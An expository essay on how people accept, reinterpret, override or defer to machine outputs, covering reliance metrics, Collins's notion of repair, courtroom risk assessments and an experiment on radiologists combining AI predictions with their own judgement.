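# How people reinterpret, override and defer to machine outputs, and who gets the credit

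## What it means to rely on, reinterpret or override a machine's output

A machine output is any prediction, score, recommendation, text or answer that a computer system gives to a person. Doctors receive them about patients who may have sepsis, judges about defendants awaiting trial, and banks about loan applicants. Far more people now get them from chatbots as ordinary prose. Most outputs have no effect until somebody acts on them. Engineers, psychologists, economists, sociologists and lawyers have studied what people do at that point, but they have not always used the same words for it.

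Usually, a machine gives an answer on a case, perhaps with a confidence figure or an explanation, and a person who sees both the case and the answer then decides. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, apply the term to AI, where the person is the judge and makes the final decision.

A person who receives a machine's output can accept it as it stands or adjust it, as a shop manager does by ordering 1,100 units after reading a forecast of 1,000. They can override it by deciding against its recommendation, or ignore it and decide as though it had never appeared. They can also reinterpret it, keeping the output but changing what they take it to mean. If a dictation program prints that a patient has "no known energies", for example, most readers will understand "allergies". Reinterpretation is easy to overlook because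 the output is recorded as accepted, although a person did part of the work.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. The definition of trust as an attitude comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automated systems badly. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on how to define appropriate trust in AI, combines the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs her attitude against the risk she perceives and then forms an intention. An intention still differs from reliance, because a person may not act on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measured participants' stated willingness to rely on the system later. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show what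 participants would do with a particular piece of advice.

Lee and See observed that trust influences reliance, especially when nobody can fully understand the automation. But someone may have to use a system she distrusts, and someone else may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with her, which doesn't show that she relies on it. A record of people's decisions therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust.

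Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance, on the most common definition, means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Lee and See's older terms, misuse and disuse, largely overlap with these terms, and they added that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree. Overreliance refers only to the result. One of several possible causes is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information.

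Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. A machine can help a person a great deal without meeting this test, because the pair may still do worse than the machine alone.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and a machine separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person gets 70 right and the machine 80. If their errors are independent, meaning that the person is just as likely to err whether the machine is right or wrong, then both are right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the person is right on 14, only the machine is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6.

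| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the machine agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They agree in 62 cases (56 rightly, 6 wrongly) and disagree in 38. Unless the machine's explanation somehow leads the person to abandon an answer they both reached, the 62 agreements yield 56 correct decisions, so the value of her review depends on the other 38 cases.

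She makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 if she always follows the machine and 70 if she always keeps her own answer. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 75 on average. If she always knew when to override the machine, she would make 56 + 24 + 14 = 94 correct decisions, so her review can add at most 14 to the machine's 80.

Poor review lowers the number of correct decisions below 80, because each override of a right output removes one. Each override of a wrong output adds one, so overriding raises the total only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The machine is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%, so a person who knows only the two track records should always defer to it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that deferring to whoever has the better record can never produce complementarity. To do better, the person has to know something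 about the particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snowy landscapes; experienced photographers recognise the scene and override it.

A reviewer who overrides the machine eight times and is right in three of them makes 80 + 3 − 5 = 78 correct decisions. She would have made 70 alone, so she may reasonably feel that the machine helped her, but her employer would have got two more correct decisions by using the machine's answers without review. At the extreme, a reviewer who overrode all 24 pieces of good advice and accepted all 14 pieces of bad advice would finish with 56.

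The score of 78 fits the average experimental result. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports, that people working with a machine did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two parties. Averages can also make the combination look better than it is. Suppose one person gets 60 cases right alone, another gets 90, and both can use the machine that gets 80. If the weaker one always accepts its answers and the stronger one always ignores them, they score 80 and 90. Their average of 85 is higher than the machine's score and their unaided average of 75, yet neither person has outscored the better of herself and the machine. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) treats this as a selection effect and distinguishes complementarity across a population from complementarity in an individual.

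The assumption of independent errors is probably generous. People and machines often draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, and then they tend to fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that shows the cost. If the person's error rate is *h*, the machine's is *m* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

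P(both wrong) = *hm* + ρ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)).

With *h* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and ρ = 0, this gives the 6 cases in the table where both are wrong. With ρ = 0.5 it gives about 15. The person is then right and the machine wrong in only about 5 cases, and the ceiling drops from 94 to about 85, although both are as accurate as before. If their errors never coincided, the ceiling would rise to 100, but this seems hard to achieve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally have the required error structure on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had limited effect.

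### What makes reliance appropriate

The common definition of appropriate reliance works poorly for the reviewer who scored 78. Of her 22 errors, 17 came from accepting a wrong output and 5 from rejecting a right one. In 6 of the 17 she had made the same mistake herself, and in the other 11 she gave up a correct answer of her own. By this count, her errors of overreliance outnumber the others by more than three to one, yet she would have scored higher by accepting every output.

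Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identified this contradiction in published research and proposed a way to resolve it. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. For the reviewer this is 30 out of 38, or 79%. They then compare the person's performance with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and separate the loss caused by following the machine too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

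If the reviewer's information would have allowed her to tell perfectly when the machine was right, the benchmark is 94, which requires following the machine in 24 of the 38 disagreements. She followed it in 30, which limits her to 88 at best. So of the 16 decisions that separate her 78 from 94, 6 come from following the machine too often and 10 from choosing the wrong occasions. If she had no information beyond the two track records, the benchmark is 80 and she should never have overridden the machine. We therefore can't tell whether her eight overrides were too few or too many without knowing what information she could have had.

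The distinction changes how we interpret experiments. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework covers a study in which Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and advice from a machine of roughly human accuracy. Participants followed the machine somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The framework also covers Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, in which the machine was so much better than the participants that even someone who used its advice ideally could have improved on it only slightly. An experiment like that can hardly show complementarity, however well people use the advice.

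Fok and Weld have a different objection to the common definition, which judges reliance by its outcome. Suppose two loan applications have identical details and the machine gives identical advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice then counts as appropriate in one case and as overreliance in the other, although no one could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the machine can be expected to outperform her. This is fairer to the decision-maker but much harder to score, since someone has to estimate whether the machine would do better, whereas grading by outcome requires only the correct answers. Researchers can reasonably keep grading by outcome, provided readers don't take "overreliance" in a results table to mean that people were careless.

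### How experiments measure reliance

In the standard experiment, the participant judges a case unaided, sees the machine's advice, and then makes a final decision. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. The experimenter compares the two judgements to see whether, and how far, the advice changed the participant's mind.

Several measures can be calculated from the same record. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the ones below, the last two of which originate with Schemmer and colleagues. The right-hand column applies each formula to the reviewer who scored 78.

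| Measure | What it counts | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the machine's, out of all decisions | 92 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the machine's answer, out of initial disagreements | 30 of 38 (79%) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final decisions, out of initial disagreements | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right | 19 of 24 (79%) |
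| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, out of cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong | 3 of 14 (21%) |

She would have given 62 of the 92 matching answers without the machine, so the agreement fraction overstates how much she deferred to it. The rate at which people accept a machine's output also doesn't determine how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a machine is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

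The bottom two rows show that she switched in 79% of the disagreements where the machine was right and in 79% (11 of 14) of those where it was wrong. She was no more likely to override bad advice than good advice. Real participants also followed much of the bad advice they received, and those in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how to count cases where a person's initial answer already matched the machine's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes them, because the person may have relied on the advice or may have kept her own view. Other researchers count a shared error as overreliance. By that method the reviewer accepted 17 of 20 wrong outputs (85%), whereas excluding initial agreement gives 11 of 14 (79%). The literature is about evenly split between the two methods,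 so rates of overreliance from different papers may not be comparable even when the behaviour was the same.

### When there is no first judgement

All of this assumes that the person formed a view before the advice arrived. Outside the laboratory, the output often appears together with the case, or is the reason for looking at the case, so there is no switch to count. An experimenter can still compare people who had advice with people who had none. In the running example, she would learn that advice raised the average from 70 to 78, but not which answers it changed from right to wrong. In a single case, the record is the same whether the person accepted the output without reading it or worked through the problem and agreed.

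Asking for a first judgement also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Fok and Weld note that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own judgement. The three-step design reduces this anchoring, so it may understate how much people defer when they see the machine's answer first. Repeated use can weaken this protection. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people classify patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from a model whose training data in one condition contained too many dengue cases. They observed that repeated use of the tool could shift the estimates participants gave before seeing the next piece of advice. This influence moves cases from the disagreement cells to the agreement cells, which the switch fraction and the two relative measures leave out.

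People sometimes decide whether to rely on a machine before they see its output. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, teams chose in advance whether to let an AI teammate answer by itself or to mute it. On others, they recorded their own guess, saw the AI suggestions and then settled on a final answer, which could be one that nobody had proposed. In 5.5% of cases, a team ended up correct although neither the humans nor the AI had been right at first. A scheme that includes only "accept" and "override" leaves out those answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explicitly allows the joint answer to differ from what either party would have said alone.

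These measures work least well for chatbots. Raees and Papangelis observe that generated text often has no fixed correct version to score it against, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a difficult letter usually hasn't written her own version first. She may keep two paragraphs, soften a third and send the result, and neither the switch fraction nor the count of overrides can describe what she did.

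## How people repair and interpret machine outputs

People often correct a machine's output without noticing. The sociologist of science Harry Collins calls this repair, and people also do it for each other in conversation. When someone mutters, the listener can usually tell from the context what the speaker means and doesn't ask him to repeat it. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, argues that people do the same for machines, which lack human social knowledge, and then credit the machine with the whole result.

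### Repairing a calculator

If you divide 7 by 11 on a basic eight-digit calculator, it shows 0.6363636, because the display has no room for the rest of the decimal. If you then multiply by 11, it shows 6.9999996. Most people will read this as 7, since they know that multiplying by 11 undoes dividing by 11. They would probably also say that the calculator got the answer right, although the number it shows is wrong and they supplied the correct one themselves.

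Collins gives the example, first used in a book he published in 1990, of converting his height from inches to centimetres. He is 69 inches tall, so he enters 69 × 2.54 and the calculator shows 175.26. He reads this as 175, because a person's height changes by more than a fraction of a millimetre with every breath. The calculator's arithmetic is correct, but nobody states a height so precisely.

Converting a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres illustrates Collins's point better than the calculator answer of 6.9999996. A manufacturer can fix 6.9999996 by making the calculator keep a few hidden digits and round the display. But how to round 175.26 depends on what the number is for, and a carpenter fitting a 69-inch shelf may need the extra 2.6 millimetres. The classroom rule of keeping as many significant figures as the input had would turn 175.26 into 180, which is too imprecise for a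 tailor. A programmer could write a special rule for heights, but only because she already knows how people talk about them. Collins holds that people pick up such knowledge by living in a society and that no set of formal rules captures all of it.

He also calls computers "social prostheses" and compares them to replacement hearts in the abstract of a talk planned for 2013, reprinted on the software-testing blog DevelopSense. A replacement heart doesn't do exactly what the old one did, so the rest of the body compensates. Similarly, the people around a computer make up for what it can't do.

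None of this shows how large the human contribution is. Someone who can round 175.26 may be unable to multiply 69 by 2.54 in her head, so the calculator still did most of the calculation. Collins shows by example that people overlook their own part, but we need experiments on how people assign credit to find out how often they do so, and by how much.

### The objection from actor-network theory

Collins's account of repair requires a clear difference between the people who do it and the machines that need it. Actor-network theorists, such as Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, deny any such inherent difference. Lilley's *The "Human-Machine" Schism in STS*, which summarises the dispute within science and technology studies, explains that for these theorists the qualities of people and machines vary with the network of relations they are in. On this view, a user, a calculator and a conversion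 factor together produce the figure of 175 centimetres, and there is no reason to give the user's part a special status.

The disagreement affects who each side holds accountable when software fails. Actor-network theorists tend to spread accountability over a network of technicians, salespeople, regulators, routines and machine parts. Collins thinks people should bear more of it because, unlike machines, they are moral agents. He also thinks people have to supervise intelligent machines, whereas his opponents suspect that human bias made the machines subordinate in the first place.

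Collins accepts that calculators and word processors affect social life, but he denies that this makes them participants in it. He tests this by reversing the roles. People cope easily with a machine's odd output, but a machine can't satisfactorily repair people's broken or context-dependent speech. In 2021 he dismissed spell-checkers and predictive text as "clunky toys". He proposed six levels of artificial intelligence and placed every existing system in the bottom two, below the level at which a machine could repair people's language as well as they repair its output.

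This is a good reply for calculators, but it depends on what machines could do at the time, so a better machine could undermine it. His view of accountability is safer, because a machine that repaired speech perfectly might still not be a moral agent.

### Whether language models have weakened the claim

Chatbots now do much of what Collins said machines couldn't, and usually give a sensible answer to a misspelt or half-finished question. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, conceded that language models undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier programs did. His criticism shifted to the source of their learning. Children learn in a small, trusting group, where people keep calling the same object by the same name, and Collins speculated that this is how they acquire the idea of truth. A language model learns from the internet,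 which contains every kind of opinion, and developers have to correct its behaviour afterwards.

Collins illustrated the problem by asking ChatGPT who he was. Its answer included six books he had supposedly written. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. Collins could repair the list because he knows what he has written, but a stranger would have had no reason to try. People correct 6.9999996 on a calculator's display because it looks odd, but an invented book title in fluent text looks like any other title.

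An anonymous referee tried a later version of ChatGPT and didn't get the same errors. Collins replied that developers could have fixed book titles by adding a check against published lists, without fixing the general tendency to fabricate. The reply is fair, but it also means that a single example is weak evidence for either side.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, attempted something closer to a test, starting from the Monty Hall problem. In this problem, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A, the host opens door C to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to B. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could have looked for the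 car. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this happened because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had inserted a correction, not because the models reasoned better.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a new variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching to win the car. They also explained the original puzzle to a group of people, asked them the new question, and received 14 replies. They discarded four, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, though some got the probabilities wrong. One person proposed switching to box C, where the goat was already visible.

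The contrast is striking, but it rests on only ten people and on models from April 2025 that developers have since replaced. The puzzle also omits what the contestant wants, so advice on winning the car isn't exactly a mistake. Collins and Thorne's explanation is even harder to test. They expect models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, because people will have written about it by then, so both failure and success would support their account. To tell whether models are reasoning better or have absorbed those discussions, someone would have to keep writing new puzzles, leave them unpublished, and try them on current models and a larger group of people.

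One of Collins and Thorne's own observations also seems to count against them. Collins made up a version where the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They admit that they don't know how. It seems unlikely that anyone had discussed that version online, so the model probably generalised from something else. They do accept that architecture, scale and training can improve models, and they limit their claim to improvements that depend mainly on what people have written.

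Collins and Thorne are more persuasive about knowledge that experts don't write down. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and it reminded them of older attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to colleagues, and language models don't take part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources, so the strength of their argument depends on how much of this knowledge is eventually written down.

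*More problems of large language models*, a follow-up to Collins's 2024 article, distinguishes 13 ways the models fail, which it attributes mainly to their sources of information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models to writing, print and internet search, because they too give people access to information that other people created. The comparison supports the view that much of the credit belongs to human writers, but it doesn't show that a model adds nothing.

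So Collins's old test no longer separates people from machines in ordinary written conversation. In many cases users still contribute knowledge the machine lacks, but anyone who claims this about a current model has to show it for the task in question.

### The ELIZA effect

A user can also supply nearly all the meaning of an output. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program written at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning parts of her sentences into questions. If she mentioned her mother, it could ask about her family. The question meant something to her because she knew her family, though the program had no information about them. The tendency to credit such a program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect. An essay in the magazine Salmagundi compares ELIZA's "patients" to the courtiers who watched the Mechanical Turk, a supposed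 chess-playing automaton. It cites both as examples of how hard people find it not to see a mind in what other people have made.

This is a generous form of repair, because ELIZA's user supplied a meaning when there was none behind the program's question. Someone who reads 6.9999996 as 7, by contrast, is recovering an answer that exists whether or not she finds it, and a friend could tell her if she got it wrong. ELIZA's role as a therapist also helped, since people expect therapists to ask vague questions and so had little reason to notice a failure.

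Collins lists ELIZA as a program that might pass an undemanding Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a person or a machine. A generous judge can carry much of the conversation herself. He prefers a demanding version, in which the judge writes in a broken or context-dependent way and sees whether her partner can make sense of it. ELIZA would quickly fail this version, but today's chatbots would do far better. A user who feels that a chatbot has understood her is therefore less likely to be mistaken than she would have been in 1966, though she still can't tell from the feeling alone how much of the meaning she supplied.

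### How a score becomes "high risk"

In institutions, several people may interpret an output before it reaches the person who decides. American courts use risk assessments to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again before trial. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) followed these assessments from the jail interview to the courtroom. She interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts from 11 states, then 48 people in Virginia, most of them pretrial officers or their supervisors. She also visited sites in eight jurisdictions.

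In Virginia, a pretrial officer gives the defendant points for a set of attributes, and the total corresponds to a risk level. The officer then looks up the risk level and the type of charge in a decision table, which gives a recommendation to release or detain.

Each step takes judgement. Officers record whether a defendant has a job, for example, and the training defines this as working 20 hours a week or being a primary caregiver. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a defendant paid tax on his earnings, because he thought the question was really about how the person structured his time. An officer with a stricter idea of employment could give the same defendant a different score. Another widely used instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, includes a question about earlier violent convictions, and state or local officials have to decide which crimes count as violent.

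The category also hides information. Suppose police rearrested 30 of every 100 past defendants with a certain score, and the decision table labels that score "high risk". A judge who hears only the label doesn't learn that the other 70 were not rearrested. She may take "high" to mean "more likely than not", although the label only compares this defendant with others.

Judges may draw conclusions about a defendant even when there is no score. Virginia's instrument requires an interview, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided arranging one by reporting that the defendant had declined. A public defender told Riley that courts then hold a note about non-cooperation against the client.

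Pretrial officers may override the recommendation if they explain their reasons to the court in writing. Many also told Riley that they intervened informally in ways they understood changed the inputs or the result, and some of these changes leave no digital trace. A judge who accepts the recommendation may therefore be accepting an officer's opinion in the form of a score.

### How judges use scores, or don't

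In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University and the American Bar Foundation, studied what happens once the score reaches the judge. Between July 2022 and July 2023, he interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. He also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

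The judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive sanctions. Esthappan attributes this to the pressures on them. They must handle many cases with few resources, and court staff most often said a hearing lasts five minutes. The law requires them to protect the public but also to impose the least restrictive conditions, and they face public criticism for their decisions. A score can make a severe decision easier to defend. Unlike the people in Collins's examples, who do part of the machine's work and give it the credit, these judges made the decision themselves and used the machine's authority to support it.

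Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. Like the agreement fraction, this figure includes decisions the judges would have made without the score. Interviews can't show how many such decisions there were, since they record judges' own accounts of what they do.

Pennsylvania judges mostly ignored the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which was supposed to help them find candidates for alternatives to prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials. Judges called the instrument "useless" and "boring", and some didn't know that their courts were meant to be using it. The sentencing commission's early data also showed no effect.

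Pruss found that the judges' main reasons for avoiding the instrument were organisational. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative, played only a secondary part, and most of the judges wanted more data. After years of public criticism, the commission had replaced the risk score shown to judges with a request to seek "additional information" on both low-risk and high-risk defendants, which usually meant ordering a report that could take 60 days. In some counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk assessment. Several judges pointed out that they could still work out the hidden score from the request.

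The two studies are compatible. In the courts Esthappan studied, pretrial officers present the score at the hearing, where a judge with a few minutes to decide can cite it as a reason. Pennsylvania's instrument offered judges more paperwork and nothing to cite. The difference in use may therefore reflect what each instrument provided more than the judges' attitudes to technology. Neither study measured whether departing from a recommendation led to more accurate decisions, which requires data on what defendants did afterwards.

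### The human work behind automation

Pretrial officers, jail staff and software testers all help a system work, but the person who sees the output may know nothing about them. The work is easier to see at a self-service checkout, where an assistant stands nearby to clear the alarm when the scale registers an unexpected weight, or to check the age of someone buying wine.

People do much of the repair of a chatbot's output before the user types anything. Collins's 2024 article cites a report in *TIME* that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, where low-paid workers labelled toxic passages. Developers used the labels to train the program how to react to such material. Trainers also ranked alternative answers to teach the model which ones people preferred. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who wrote of systems trained on human labels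 that "the performance appears human because it is human". That goes too far if it means that the program only repeats its labellers, since it also responds to text they never saw. But a user who finds a chatbot tactful is partly responding to the judgement of labellers and trainers she doesn't know about.

Collins and Thorne give a reason to expect such correction to continue. New ideas and problems keep appearing, and people usually talk about them before writing about them, so a model that learns from text will lag behind. The same should apply to content moderation, because people invent new insults and give old words new meanings. The amount of human work may still change. Once the workers in Kenya had labelled a passage, developers could reuse the label, whereas a shop needs its assistant every time the alarm goes off.

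## How people combine a machine's prediction with their own judgement

After interpreting a machine's output, a person still has to decide how far to change her own view. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 31% chance of a disease, and a program that has analysed the same patient's X-ray gives 40%. If only 10% of such patients have the disease, the doctor and the program have both found evidence for it, so the right answer may be above 40% rather than the average of the two figures, about 35%. To judge how well people combine such estimates, economists use an ideally rational benchmark like the one in Guo and colleagues' framework, but apply it to beliefs.

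### The Bayesian benchmark

The ideal calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if she doesn't. If the pieces of evidence are independent among patients with the disease, and also among those without it, then

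posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio.

The doctor's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The machine's evidence has a ratio of 6, which on its own turns the same odds into 6 to 9, or 40%.

Now suppose the doctor and the machine are both partly responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, which contributes a factor of 3 to each ratio. The doctor's 4 is then 3 × 4/3, and the machine's 6 is 3 × 2. The shadow should count only once, so the combined ratio is 3 × 4/3 × 2 = 8. The posterior odds are 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%. Because the doctor has already taken the shadow into account, the machine's output should only double her odds.

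A doctor who treats the two as independent multiplies 4 by 6 and gets odds of 24 to 9, or 73%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and the economists Enke and Zimmermann have demonstrated it in experiments on how people form beliefs.

The doctor can also give the machine's evidence too little weight. Economists usually measure this in log odds, where multiplying likelihood ratios becomes adding their logarithms. Halving the weight replaces the likelihood ratio with its square root, so the machine's ratio of 6 becomes 2.45. The table shows the effect of each error alone and of both together.

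| What the doctor does with the machine's evidence | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 4 | 31% |
| Counts only the new part, at full weight (correct) | 8 | 47% |
| Counts only the new part, at half weight | 5.7 | 39% |
| Counts all of it, at full weight | 24 | 73% |
| Counts all of it, at half weight | 9.8 | 52% |

The doctor who makes both errors ends up closer to the right answer than one who makes either error alone. Double-counting the shadow pushes her estimate up, and discounting the machine pulls it back down. If we corrected only her distrust of the machine, her estimate would rise from 52% to 73% and be less accurate.

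But this depends on how much information the two sources share. If they shared none, the correct estimate would be 73%, and half weight would make the doctor's estimate far too low. A weight of 0.39 gives 47% in the original case, but no single weight is right for every patient.

Sometimes no positive weight on the machine's output improves the doctor's estimate. Suppose the machine's ratio is 2 and the shadow still contributes a factor of 3. The rest of the machine's evidence has a ratio of 2/3, which counts against the disease, so the doctor should lower her estimate from 31% to 23%. If she overlooks the overlap, a ratio of 2 looks like mild support, and she raises her estimate to 47%, or to 39% at half weight. If doctors should treat anyone whose risk is above one in three, she would rightly have left this patient untreated without the machine, but she treats him after seeing its output.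 The output was still informative, because a doctor who accounted for the overlap would have been more confident about not treating him.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals make these errors. The paper first circulated in 2023, and its August 2026 version covers 227 radiologists. Most came from companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and the rest worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

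The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They always saw the X-ray, and the experimenters varied whether they also saw an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions but doesn't use the referring doctor's notes, the vital signs or the laboratory results. This was the radiologists' private information, and it can change a diagnosis. For example, an opaque patch on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

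For each condition, the radiologist moved a slider labelled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to show how probable she thought it was. Unless she had ruled the condition out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality.

Measuring how a radiologist updates her beliefs requires her judgement of the same patient with and without the prediction, but she may remember the patient. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In another, 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the prediction and then again with it. The main results were similar across the designs.

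Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. The experimenters counted a condition as present if the radiologists' average probability for it was above 50%.

By this standard the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding about 85% of the time. Statistically combining the program's prediction with a radiologist's judgement raised this to 88%, so using both could be more accurate than using the program alone.

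The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the program's by 18.3%, but their average accuracy didn't improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, which shows that the private information was useful.

The average combines gains and losses. The prediction improved radiologists' performance when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened it when the program was unsure. It also worsened the performance of radiologists who had been confident, without it, that the finding was absent. This is hard to reconcile with rational updating, because someone who understands new evidence should on average do at least as well with it as without it.

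### What the radiologists got wrong

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists updated with a log-odds equation:

log odds reported with the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own evidence.

An ideally rational radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that leaves out whatever she already knew. The version that best fitted the data has *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and a ratio that ignores the overlap between the prediction and what she already knew. The radiologists therefore gave the prediction about a quarter of its proper weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

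With these weights, the doctor in the example would arrive at 44%, close to the correct 47%. The radiologists nevertheless gained nothing on average, because the overlap varied from case to case. In 25% of assessments, the prediction taken at face value pointed in the right direction and no more strongly than it should have. Seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 9.5 percentage points. In 52%, it pointed in the right direction but too strongly, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the other 22.5%, it pointed in the wrong direction, as it did for the doctor whose 31% should have fallen to 23%, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by how often they occurred, these effects almost cancel out.

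This also helps to explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas rational updating would have lowered them. A radiologist who has already seen a suspicious patch might expect the program to give a figure higher than 30%, in which case a prediction of 30% is a reason to doubt her reading. If the finding is rare, though, 30% can look like evidence for it.

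### Why so few cases should go to both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case once the program has made its prediction: the program alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the participants' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

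For airspace opacity, the program should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more human readings become worth paying for, until radiologists are involved in 51% of cases. In most of these, they should decide without seeing the prediction. When the program predicts with confidence that the finding is absent, seeing the prediction helps the radiologist, but the program does better alone and costs nothing. When the prediction is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing it.

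If radiologists were rational, it would be best to show them the prediction in every case they handled. The program should still handle 21% of cases alone when a missed finding costs $10,000, because a radiologist would reach the same decision at greater expense. The recommendation to keep people and predictions apart therefore depends on radiologists' errors in reasoning, and it would change if they learned to avoid them.

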